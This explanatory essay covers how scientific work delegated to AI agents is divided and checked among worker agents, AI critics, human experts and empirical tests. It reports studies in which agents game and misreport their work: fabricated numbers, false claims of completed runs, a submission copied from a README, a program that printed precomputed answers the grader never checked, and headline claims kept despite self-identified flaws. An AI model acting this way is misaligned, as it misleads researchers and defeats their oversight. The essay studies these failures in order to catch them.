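# Dividing scientific work and its checking among AI agents, AI critics, human experts and empirical tests

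## The four roles and the kinds of error they must catch

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, search the literature and read and write files, so it can take research from a question to a written draft. By 2026 scientists were giving agents whole analyses in genetics, brain imaging, astronomy and economics. Agents make mistakes, many of them hard to spot in a finished write-up, so anyone who delegates research to them must also decide who or what will check it. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, write that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion fixed beforehand, and that humans remain the responsible authors however much they delegate.

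The worker is the AI agent that does the research task. It writes code, runs analyses and drafts claims. The critic is a second AI model, or a fresh session of the same one, that looks for faults in the worker's output. The domain expert is a human who knows the field well enough to judge whether a method or result makes sense. An empirical test is a check whose outcome depends on something outside the models, such as reference code, data the worker never had, a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. If the test compares the worker's output with a trusted reference output, that reference is called an oracle.

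### One small analysis

In an invented case, an ecologist wants to know how much streamside trees cool a river in summer. She has temperature readings and shade estimates for 72 sites. She gives the worker the data from 60 sites and keeps the data from the other 12 to herself.

The worker cleans the readings, fits a regression of temperature on shade, and writes that fully shaded sites are 2.1 °C cooler than open ones "across 60 sites". It also produces code, a cleaned data file and a log. Anything the work produces besides the write-up is called an artifact. The research trace is the full record of what the worker did, in order, with its artifacts.

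The critic compares the draft with the trace and finds that the worker dropped eight sites with missing readings, so the estimate uses 52 sites. The critic reports this, and the worker fixes the sentence. The critic raises no issue with the regression, because the code does what the draft describes.

The ecologist does object to the regression. Most of the shaded sites are in the hills, where the water is colder with or without trees. The trace doesn't include this, but she knows it from visiting the streams. She has the worker add altitude to the model, and the estimate drops to 0.9 °C.

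Last comes the empirical test. Before the work began, the ecologist wrote down that the model must predict her 12 reserved sites to within 0.5 °C on average. A short script finds an average error of 0.4 °C, and the model passes. (The first model might have passed too, since shade and altitude probably go together at those 12 sites as well. Tests have limits.)

Authority in this example is deliberately uneven. The worker may settle details of code and wording within the plan the ecologist approved. The critic may raise findings but may not approve anything. The test determines only whether a single quantity meets a threshold that a person chose. The ecologist can change the question or the method and decides whether to release the result. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting manuscripts with AI help, similarly leaves decisions about scientific validity, adequacy of the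 method, sufficiency of the evidence and final release to the manuscript's human owner. The reason is accountability. If one language model writes a claim and another approves it, the work can look reviewed although no responsible person has looked at it.

A gate is a point at which work stops until a human or AI with authority approves it. In *VALG* (2026), an agent system for machine-learning theory, human experts decide which theorem is worth pursuing. Once the theorem and the review criteria are fixed, AI reviewers assess each part of the proof before the system builds on it.

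### Classes of error

Execution and transcription errors are the simplest kind. A job crashes, a planned run never starts, or someone copies a number wrongly. One example is the count of 60 sites that should have been 52. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes another. The agent Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the script's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

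A silent error is a wrong but plausible result from code that runs without reporting a problem. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, built one into a benchmark task in which the agent must find regions of the genome carrying a certain chemical mark. This mark spreads over broad stretches, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. The program finishes and returns an answer that looks complete, but the broad stretches are broken into fragments and the total marked region is too small. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), by Phylo, the company behind the research agent Biomni, describes a user who receives a clean plot, a ranked gene list and a confident interpretation, while the wrong normalization is hidden in the agent's trace.

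*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent error that arose in real use of the team's system, Brain Researcher. The hypothesis was that people with schizophrenia differ from controls more in the connections between brain domains than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every statistically significant result as support, even those in the opposite direction, so support looked almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code, outputs and plots. When scored correctly, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The team then wrote a fixed check that the sign of the result matches the hypothesis, so code now catches this particular error instead of an expert.

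A claim–artifact mismatch is a statement in the write-up that the code, logs or data do not support. The worst form is fabrication, where nothing supports the claim. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 agent runs and found numbers for runs that never happened and method sections describing procedures that the code never implements.

Workers also produce results tuned to pass a test. One agent in that study had to learn from training examples how to solve differential equations. The task's README file gave the exact solution of one equation, and the agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data. The submission's error was close to zero. Another agent, working on quantum error correction, submitted a program that by default wrote out a precomputed answer. The program ran the real search only if a switch was turned on, and the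 grader never turned it on. Leakage of test data into development is the same kind of error. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found such a leak in their own system, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the sandbox and re-ran the affected research.

If the method or causal design is unsound, the comparison does not support the claim, even when the code is correct and the draft is accurate. Leaving out altitude was an error of this kind. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy load of buildings and reported that the simple model won by 22.4%. The neural network had hardly trained. It explained about 8% of the variance, and the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical. The agent wrote in its own review section that the headline result was uninterpretable, but still opened the abstract with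 it.

In a structural error, the approach cannot represent the thing under study, however one adjusts its parameters. If the ecologist's model treats every site independently, for example, it cannot account for a shaded stretch that receives already warm water from a long open one above it. No coefficient on local shade or altitude can express that. The boundary with the previous class is blurry, since no parameter setting can supply a missing variable either. But fixing the missing altitude took one more column in the same regression, whereas accounting for flow requires a model in which sites depend on one another.

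The last kind of error is poor judgment of what is worth doing. In the study by Fei and colleagues, an agent was scored on its average across six sub-problems. It correctly identified the one dragging the average down, at −12.1, but made only one failed attempt on it and spent the rest of its budget improving a sub-problem it had already won. The average rose from −2.03 to −1.96. A whole project can also produce a correct result that matters to no one. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* describes the work of the physicist Matthew Schwartz with Claude, whose results he found often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist warned that one of them would probably be met with indifference, then helped turn it into a better model. According to Stanford University (2026), James Zou, a computer scientist and co-author of *DiscoveryAgent*, values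 AI reviewers for finding errors and gaps but considers them limited in judging the relative significance of research.

### Recall, precision and F1

A check can miss errors or raise false alarms, and the two failures are measured separately. Suppose a draft contains 20 real errors, and the critic raises 15 flags, of which 12 are right. Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds, here 12/20 = 0.60. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 12/15 = 0.80. Eight errors stay in the draft, and someone has to spend time on the three false alarms.

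F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a critic can't score well by flagging everything. If a draft has 100 statements and 20 are wrong, a critic that flags all 100 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Its F1 is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 0.60.

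Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to know how many errors there are. One solution is to plant errors. Queen and colleagues planted false claims in their system's traces, and an AI auditor identified them with an F1 of 96.5%. Natural errors are probably harder to catch, because they may have shaped the whole record, whereas a planted claim contradicts a record that is otherwise consistent. The alternative is to have experts label real runs. Fei and colleagues did this for 50 runs, and against those labels their AI judge reached a precision of 85.4%, a recall of 80.7% and an F1 of 83.0%, well ahead of a model that read only the transcript.

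### How often workers err

*Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, gives the clearest recent counts. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished computational projects that follow up on existing papers, and specified what a successful follow-up had to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15, for a total of 135 submissions. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, no time limit and up to five relaunches to improve its work. The task description stated the rules of conduct, including that every number had to be traceable to a log.

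None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely reported work as completed. A submission could have more than one of these problems.

| Agent (15 submissions each) | Paper does not match code | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work | Failed integrity check |
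|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 90 | 85 | 68 | 114 |

Error rates differ so widely between agents that a rate means little unless the model is named. A submission fails the check if it fails a single item, but the six agents that failed every time also did so when the pass mark was 90% of items, so this strictness does not explain their results. The result for GPT-6-Astra needs more caution because Lee and colleagues used the same model as the judge, taking a majority over four gradings. The judge agreed with human experts on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its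 goal. But the experts read only papers by Claude-Opus-5, Claude-Fable-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and nobody asked them specifically about integrity. The comparison therefore does not show whether the judge graded its own work more leniently.

The researchers also read 64 of the runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work leniently, either treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or accepting a result despite contrary evidence.

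Fei and colleagues found much the same with a mostly older set of models. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 failures in their 800 runs. In 72.1% of runs the code departed from the method in the report, and in 82.5% the agent noted a critical flaw during its own review but reported its conclusion unchanged. These percentages are approximate because the labels come from the AI judge described above, and its measured precision implies that human checkers would reject about one in seven. Fabrication varied far more between systems, with made-up results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max.

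Models also do worse as tasks move from handling data towards forming ideas. In *DISCERN*, eight models earned perfect scores on 60.8% of data-preparation evaluations, 34.2% of analysis evaluations and 0.6% of hypothesis evaluations. The 0.6% figure overstates the drop somewhat, because a perfect score on those evaluations also required novelty.

### How laboratories package the roles

Some research groups build the division of roles into their systems. In DiscoveryAgent, the scientist chooses or rewrites the hypothesis before each round, agents run the analyses, and separate audit agents use the stored record to answer the scientist's questions. Commercial products now offer a critic as a standard feature.

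Anthropic released Claude Science, a desktop research application, on June 30, 2026. The launch post, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), promised a reviewer agent that flags incorrect citations, untraceable numbers and figures that do not match their code. According to Anthropic's more exact documentation, *The reviewer*, the agent rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved artifacts and the execution record. It looks for results reported as computed when nothing ran, values that contradict their source file, plan steps left undone, and conclusions that the method does not support. Claude then has to correct the work or explain why the finding does not apply. Claude therefore responds to the finding first, and a user who disagrees has to open the finding and read it.

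The reviewer does not re-run analyses or judge whether the method was right for the research question. In the ecologist's river example, it should catch the 52 sites but is not responsible for flagging the missing altitude. Anthropic's *Claude Science* tells users that the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors" and that they must verify results before relying on them. Users also approve each new folder, network host and remote job.

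Early users encountered this limit. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) describes an analysis of how species move between threat categories on the IUCN Red List. The user, a University of Virginia researcher, approved the plan and let the agent work for about two hours. When he skimmed the code, he found choices and assumptions he would not have made. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute, who pairs writing agents with reviewer agents to produce long literature reviews, said the reviews still contained occasional mistakes and needed careful human checking. He also wanted the agent to better weigh the quality of the papers it cites.

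Biomni began at Stanford and now belongs to the spin-out Phylo. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* reports that it performs at a near-human level on tasks such as database queries and molecular cloning, but is weak at novel experimental reasoning and deep biological synthesis. Its critic, Scientific Review, has a broader scope than Anthropic's. Phylo describes it as a separate agent that checks a finished answer for scientific errors, incorrect use of data, unsupported claims and missing limitations. Users normally start it by hand, since the automatic mode is experimental and off by default. Neither company gives a recall or precision figure in its description of its reviewer, so a buyer cannot tell how far to trust a review that finds no problems. Phylo calls the output "a critique, not a certification". For clinical, regulatory, safety-critical or publication-ready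 work, it asks users to inspect the data and files, open the cited sources, confirm tool versions and statistical assumptions, reproduce key calculations independently, and have a qualified person review the conclusions.

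## Deciding which stages belong to code, to the model and to the expert

A delegated study has roughly six stages: choosing a question, preparing the data, picking a method, computing the estimates, interpreting them and releasing the result. For each stage, someone has to decide who does the work and who can stop it, and these can be different parties. In the river example, the worker chose the regression, but only the ecologist could reject it.

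Fixed code suits stages where people know the right procedure beforehand. A tested script treats every dataset the same way, and anyone can rerun it. It also repeats any mistake it contains, like the genome software whose default setting broke broad marks into fragments. Language models suit stages that involve generating many candidate ideas, reading the literature or drafting. Experts have to decide whether a question matters and whether an assumption holds in the real world, because nobody can write a complete test for either in advance.

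Designers differ on how often the expert should step in. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers seven modes of human intervention. One runs with no human input, another pauses at three gates (literature screening, experiment design and final quality review), a third involves the researcher at six decision points, and the strictest requires approval at every stage. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, records each human intervention in the research trace. In its case study, humans gave nine approvals at points where the work could branch. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, grades systems on five levels of autonomy, partly by who has the authority to validate results. At the middle level, the AI may carry out long stretches of a workflow, but humans still verify and accept the results.

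There is little evidence on which arrangement works. *Agon* (2026) notes that few systems define where they require human judgment, and that *AutoResearchClaw* compared its modes using scripted expert interventions.

### The HLER experiment

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest direct test, which compared two ways of dividing up empirical social science using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the paper's system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), the model does the reasoning and writing, fixed R code handles data preparation and estimation, and work stops at three gates. In the comparison pipeline, the model also writes the code for data preparation and estimation, and there are no gates between stages. Agents shared by both pipelines, such as the one that proposes questions, had identical prompts.

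| Stage | Who does the work in HLER | Who can stop it in HLER | Comparison pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Model proposes candidates | Human selects or rejects (gate 1) | Model, no gate |
| Data preparation | Fixed code | No gate | Code written by the model |
| Method | Model proposes and criticises a causal design | Human approves or rejects (gate 2) | Model, no gate |
| Estimation | Fixed code | No gate | Code written by the model |
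| Interpretation | Model drafts, a model reviewer asks for changes | No gate of its own | Same as HLER |
| Release | Model hands over the draft | Human approves or refuses (gate 3) | No gate |

In HLER, the human chooses the question and approves the method before seeing any estimates, and so cannot pick the design that gives the most attractive answer. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a question and an analysis before they see results, has the same purpose but is usually voluntary. HLER's software enforces the order.

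The main experiment had 200 runs, 25 for each pipeline on each of four datasets. The datasets were the UK Biobank, which has health data on about 500,000 people; two Chinese surveys, the China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS); and a panel built from Qing-dynasty population registers in Liaoning from about 1749 to 1909. Another 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately. The team settled the design, the grading rubric and the main hypotheses before collecting data.

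Three graders, all PhD-level economists or quantitative social scientists, assessed all 280 runs without knowing which pipeline had produced them. Each gave a pass or fail on three criteria, and the majority decided. The criteria were whether the data could answer the research question, whether the causal design was credible, and whether the reported results were consistent with the run's own estimates. The graders' mean pairwise kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67.

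HLER did better on every criterion. Out of 100 runs, feasible studies rose from 37 to 83, credible designs from 31 to 65 and consistent reports from 29 to 78. Critical failures fell from 72 to 16. The graders assigned each failed run to its most consequential type of failure:

| Main type of failure | HLER (100 runs) | Comparison (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data cannot answer | 4 | 17 |
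| Data-processing or execution error | 1 | 1 |
| Causal design that does not hold | 5 | 15 |
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that contradicts the estimates | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 72 |

Zhu and colleagues predicted that HLER would help most on data the model knew least, and they used the number of PubMed results for each dataset's name as a rough measure of familiarity. The Liaoning registers, with two results, showed the largest gap in failures, with 22 of 25 comparison runs failing against 4 of 25 with HLER. The other datasets don't follow the pattern, so support for the prediction comes from a single unusual dataset. CHARLS has fewer PubMed results than the UK Biobank (5,175 against 18,601) but showed a smaller gap, with 16 failures in the comparison runs and 5 with HLER, against 16 and 3 for the Biobank.

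### A stricter count of failures

The fall from 72% to 16% depends on how Zhu and colleagues classified runs stopped at the publication gate. When the person at the gate refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the run counted as a success, since the flawed claim went no further. The comparison pipeline had no gates, so none of its runs could count as successes in this way.

Readers can partly undo the rule by using the scores on the three criteria. Of the 100 HLER runs, 17 failed on feasibility, 35 on causal design and 22 on consistency. At least 35 runs therefore failed one or more criteria, and the total is higher if different runs failed on different criteria. The comparison pipeline stays at about 72. On this count, HLER roughly halves the failure rate at best, which is still a large gain but smaller than the more than fourfold gain in the headline.

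Readers of the finished papers would want a different number, the share of released studies that have a critical flaw. At least 19 HLER runs lacked a credible design but did not count as failures, presumably because a gate stopped them. If so, at most 81 studies went forward, and 16 of them, or about one in five, were flawed. The paper does not report how many runs the gates stopped or how many sound studies they rejected. Under this coding, a gatekeeper who rejected every study, citing a design flaw each time, would have a failure rate of zero.

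The rule also weakens the blinding. Only HLER could produce a record that ends in a refusal at a gate, so a grader who saw one would know which pipeline produced it.

In one CHNS run, the model proposed to estimate the effect of a rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents around the scheme's introduction. That works only if inflammation had followed parallel trends in the two groups beforehand, and a fixed diagnostic found that it had not (t = −4, p < 0.001). The model understated the problem in its early drafts and treated narrower samples as a possible fix. It treated the problem as fatal only after further rounds of review, and the human at the publication gate then refused approval. The run supports using fixed diagnostics and a final gate, but it gives less support to the method gate, because the diagnostic belonged to that stage and the study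 still went on to a full draft.

Gates also can't supply information that the data lack. In a CHARLS run, the model used an elaborate machine-learning method to estimate how joining an employee insurance scheme affects older people's use of outpatient care. Joining the scheme closely followed retirement, and health shocks can make people retire earlier, so even flexible modelling couldn't separate the effect of insurance from that of illness. The final draft reported an association and toned down its policy claims. Problems like this help explain why causal design remained the weakest criterion, with 35% of HLER runs failing it.

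### Fixed code or gates?

The 80 additional runs used only CHNS and CHARLS and covered the four on/off combinations of the two features, with 20 runs for each. The table converts the published rates into counts and adds exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Fixed code | Gates | Failed runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 6% to 44% |
| Yes | No | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 15% to 59% |
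| No | Yes | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 23% to 68% |
| No | No | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 46% to 88% |

With so few runs, only the top and bottom rows differ clearly. Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives p ≈ 0.004 for 4 failures against 14. Removing only the gates adds three failures, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p ≈ 0.48). Removing only the fixed code adds five (p ≈ 0.18).

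Pooling the rows gives 40 runs on each side of each comparison. With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it (p ≈ 0.01). With gates, 13 of 40 failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them (p ≈ 0.11). The ablation therefore supports fixed code more firmly than gates, even though the paper's title is about human attention and the coding rule favored gates.

Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two features reinforce each other. Removing one adds three failures and removing the other adds five, while removing both adds ten, so the evidence for reinforcement is a difference of two runs.

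It is odd that fixed code helps this much when the main experiment found only one data-processing failure in each pipeline. Zhu and colleagues take the low number as confirmation that fixed components are reliable, but the model's own code did just as well on this measure. Perhaps the grading missed some data-processing errors. Each failed run is counted under only one type of failure, and the rubric does not require graders to re-run any code, so a silent error could easily go unnoticed. Fixed code may also prevent other kinds of failure. For example, if a tested routine always prints the regression table in the same form, the model is less likely to misreport it. The paper does not break the ablation down by type of failure, so both explanations remain possible.

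Fixed code restricts the methods a study can use. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, describe an earlier version from March that could run ordinary regressions, fixed-effects panels, difference-in-differences and event studies, but not instrumental variables or regression discontinuity, which many economic studies need. Two of its 14 runs failed during estimation because the subsamples were too sparse. Both times the system logged the error and halted, and the researcher could adjust the sample and start again, which is much easier than dealing with an error that produces a plausible number.

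The March paper also has the better evidence on the question stage. Before proposing anything, the model received an inventory of the dataset's variables and a statistical profile of them. Two researchers judged 69 of its 79 questions feasible (87%). Given only the dataset's name and a broad topic, the same model produced 34 feasible questions out of 82 (41%), and the most common failure was proposing variables that did not exist. An inventory takes none of the expert's time and removes most of the impossible questions before the gate. The expert still has to judge whether a feasible question is worth asking. Generating questions easily also carries a risk, since someone who tests many and reports only the significant one will publish flukes. HLER keeps a log of the rejected candidates, but Zhu and Wang stress that researchers must still correct for the number of hypotheses they try.

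### Who acted at the gates

Zhu and colleagues credit human oversight in their June paper, so it matters who exercised it. They refer throughout to a human principal investigator, but their methods also mention "gate-specific approval agents" and gate prompts, both of which the comparison pipeline leaves out. These terms suggest that a language model prepared the decisions, or perhaps made some of them. Neither the methods nor the appendices explain how the agents and the human shared the work, who the gatekeepers were, how many there were, or whether they knew the datasets.

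The team also did not record how long the gatekeepers took or what they looked at. Across both parts of the experiment, 140 runs had gates, for a total of up to about 420 decisions. The paper reports that a run takes 20 to 25 minutes, the same as Zhu and Wang reported for the earlier version with two gates. If that includes the human decisions, each can have taken only a few minutes. If it covers only machine time, the amount of expert time is unknown. A laboratory that wants to copy HLER therefore knows where to put the gates, but not what sort of person should make the decisions or how many hours to budget.

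All these rates also come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model might well narrow the gap. Invented references and misreported estimates make up more than half of the comparison pipeline's failures, and Lee and colleagues found that some newer agents make far fewer false statements about their own work than others do. It is less clear whether a newer model would also propose better causal designs.

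### A formula for the expert's attention

Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for how an expert should divide oversight between a gate at one particular stage and general supervision of the whole workflow:

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ × n × ψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here λ* is the best share of attention to spend at the gate, from 0 to 1. The number of candidate outputs the model generates at that stage is n. The productivity of attention is ψ_A at the gate and ψ_Z in general supervision. The last symbol, χ, describes how the quality of the candidates varies. A high χ means that they are all about equally good, and a low χ means that a few are much better than the rest. (It is the shape parameter of a Fréchet distribution, which economists often use to model the best of many random draws.)

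The formula balances two effects on quality. In the model, general supervision multiplies the quality of a stage's output by exp(ψ_Z(1 − λ)). Handling many candidates lowers quality, multiplying it by exp(−χ n e^(−ψ_A λ)), and time at the gate reduces this penalty. At λ*, shifting a little attention either way does not improve quality.

With invented values of χ = 2, n = 5, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2, the expression inside the logarithm is 2 × 5 × 4 / 2 = 20. Its natural logarithm is about 3.0, so λ* is 3.0/4 ≈ 0.75, and the expert should spend three quarters of the available attention at the gate. With one candidate instead of five, the expression is 4 and λ* drops to about 0.35. If the expression is 1 or less, the best choice is no gate at all, so the model allows for full automation. λ* can also exceed 1. With χ = 2, n = 5 and both productivities at 1, the formula gives 2.3, or 230% of the expert's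 attention, and in practice the expert should spend all of it at the gate.

None of this comes from the data, because the experiment only turned gates on or off without varying the share of attention, and nobody estimated χ, ψ_A or ψ_Z. Zhu and colleagues chose the form of the penalty for its simplicity. The resulting formula gives a model whose output varies wildly, and which therefore has a low χ, less time at the gate than a consistent one, which is the opposite of what most supervisors would do. The model's familiarity with the data does not enter λ*. It affects only how much the gates are predicted to help, which the PubMed counts were meant to test.

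### Open choices and fixed contracts

*VALG* divides authority according to whether the criteria for success have been fixed yet. Its early stages survey the literature, select research perspectives, propose ideas and turn an idea into a precise theorem. These stages require judgments of research value, so after each one a human expert can approve the output, edit it or send it back with comments. The finished theorem and its assumptions then set the criteria that the later stages must meet.

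From that point, AI reviewers take over, and none reviews a proof it wrote. Separate reviewers check the outline of the proof, whether the whole argument can work, and each step. Once the system has assembled the proof, four more look for missing dependencies, invalid derivations, misused citations and boundary cases that break the result. The argument for using AI here is that the target and the criteria stay fixed during the review.

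This works only if nobody changes the contract to suit the proof. When a proof fails, *VALG* sends the work back to the smallest part that could fix it. If the theorem is the obstacle, the system opens a new variant and records how it relates to the original question, so that a weaker theorem can't silently replace the one the expert approved. The team ran the system with GPT-5.6-Sol on nine subproblems from open-problem papers at COLT 2026, a conference on learning theory. The system fully solved two and produced special cases, restricted results or conditional theorems for the other seven. A reviewer can confirm that a special case meets its contract, but a person still has to decide whether it was worth proving.

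The rule is a reasoned design choice, but *VALG* does not test it against another division of labour. Its autopilot mode, which approves the early stages by default, would be a natural comparison. The rule fits HLER quite well, with questions and causal designs on the open side and estimation on the fixed side. But a theorem is an unusually complete contract, and a causal design is less so. The design may assume that rural and urban residents were on parallel paths before an insurance scheme, and an AI reviewer could find that the analysis follows the approved plan perfectly even if that assumption is false.

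### Steering between rounds

Queen and colleagues compared two runs of DiscoveryAgent. A machine-learning scientist with experience of protein modelling steered one, and the agent chose its own hypotheses in the other. The task in both was to predict how mutations change protein function, using laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. The team scored each final model on mutations the agents had not seen, using the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings.

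The steered model had a median correlation of 0.551, against 0.531 for the autonomous one, and did better in 134 of the 217 experiments (p ≈ 0.0006). The scientist's guidance led the agent to learn the effects of mutations directly from the laboratory data, whereas the autonomous run mostly combined the scores of existing pretrained models.

The steered and autonomous runs differed in more than steering. The steered run used Claude Opus 4.6 to write and run code for its first eight rounds and Sonnet 4.6 afterwards, while the autonomous run used Sonnet 4.6 throughout. They also had different research budgets. Queen and colleagues say they cannot credit the gain to steering alone. In their baselines, a simple coding agent running in a loop reached 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That 0.025 gap could be chance, but it is larger than the 0.020 gap between the steered and autonomous runs.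 There was also only one run of each kind, so the small p-value shows that the models from these two runs differ across the 217 experiments, but not that a second steered run would win again.

The experts' accounts are more informative about when the agent should stop for expert review. An economist using DiscoveryAgent for a descriptive study of home insurance found that the agent kept drifting into causal claims, and corrected it between rounds. An astronomer had to keep restating the aim of a galaxy study in the early rounds, but found it less tiring to leave the agent alone within each round than to give constant approvals.

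In a computational biologist's study, the agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it put every gene starting with "CD" in one family, which compromised the round's conclusion. A later audit exposed the mistake. The biologist controlled the hypothesis, but the error was in data preparation, so a gate between rounds was poorly placed to catch it.

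HLER would assign that stage to fixed code, but the code would still have applied the same bad definition. Zhu and colleagues concede that the boundary is blurry, since choosing variables takes judgment as well as computation. It makes sense to split the stage so that the expert approves the definitions in writing and the code applies them. In the river study, the ecologist would decide what counts as a fully shaded site, and a script would then label all 60 sites.

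## Choosing and writing the empirical tests

Once the expert has approved the question, the method and the definitions, someone has to decide what result would show that the work is wrong, preferably before the worker starts. People who have already seen a result tend to find reasons why it is good enough. An agent that writes its own test can also make the same mistake in the work and in the test, as Claude-Fable-5 did with its completion checker.

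The worker still needs some tests it can see. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, writes that an agent on a long autonomous run needs a way to know whether it is making progress. But an agent can fit its work to any test it can see, so whoever sets the task should hold back a second set for the final decision, as the ecologist did with 12 of her 72 sites.

Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 405 tasks about natural disasters for *EarthVerse*. In each task, the agent gets a question and a folder of files but cannot see the scoring target or the program that computes the correct answer. The team rejected any task whose wording gave away a filename or a number that identified the answer. They also checked that each question asked for what the hidden target scored, since otherwise an agent could answer the question correctly and still fail.

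A hidden test can lose its value even if the answers stay secret. In a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians posed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had not published, and OpenAI claimed correct answers to six. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved some of the problems before the challenge came out, and the prompt for another problem suggested a specific type of argument. Anyone who runs a hidden test should therefore record everything they tell the worker.

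### Reference code

Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver. Such programs follow light and matter through the early universe to predict the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the afterglow of the Big Bang. Cosmologists already have two standard solvers, CLASS and CAMB. The new one had to be differentiable, meaning that it also computes how its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This makes fitting cosmological models to data much faster.

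CLASS was the reference for checking the agent's code. The plan called for the code to have all of CLASS's features and to match its main outputs within 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma chose 0.1% because CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about that level. The agent wrote unit tests against CLASS and ran them continuously. The suggested rules for such projects include running the suite before every commit and never committing code that breaks a passing test. A log listed failed approaches, so that later sessions would not repeat them, and recorded accuracy at key points.

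After a few days the solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs, which is looser than the original target of 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma adds that the solver is not production-grade, because in some regimes it does not match CLASS closely enough.

For a while the agent tested its code at only one set of cosmological parameters, which can hide many bugs. If the chosen universe has no spatial curvature, for example, a wrong curvature term contributes nothing and the outputs still match the oracle's. The agent also had trouble with gauge conventions, which are different but equivalent ways of describing small ripples in the early universe, and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist "would spot instantly". Mishra-Sharma knows the field only at a high level and could not have built the solver himself in a reasonable time. The oracle could reveal a discrepancy even when nobody present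 recognised its cause.

Comparing intermediate quantities as well as final ones helps locate errors. A small error in calculating how the early universe forms its first atoms shifts everything computed afterwards, and a comparison with CLASS at each stage shows where the two programs first disagree. Reference code also makes hidden tests easy to create, because the supervisor can draw new parameter values after the agent has finished and run both programs on them.

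Mishra-Sharma recommends a loop for agents that stop too early. It sends the agent back to work, up to 20 times in the example, until the agent reports that it has reached 0.1% error across the whole parameter range. A script that measures the error would be a safer stopping rule than the agent's report.

Agreement with CLASS shows that the two programs compute the same thing under the conditions tested. A faithful copy will also reproduce any error in CLASS. The new feature, the derivatives, needs a separate test because matching outputs do not guarantee correct derivatives. One option is to compare them with estimates made by running CLASS twice with slightly different inputs and dividing the change in output by the change in input.

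### Known limits and identities

Often there is no reference code because nobody has computed the answer before. The result may still have to satisfy known equations or reduce to a known answer in a special case.

In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) used such checks on a formula that came from a model. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use an amplitude to calculate the probability of an interaction. Physicists had often presumed that the amplitude for one gluon of negative helicity (a spin orientation) and the rest positive was zero at the simplest level of approximation. The team found that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

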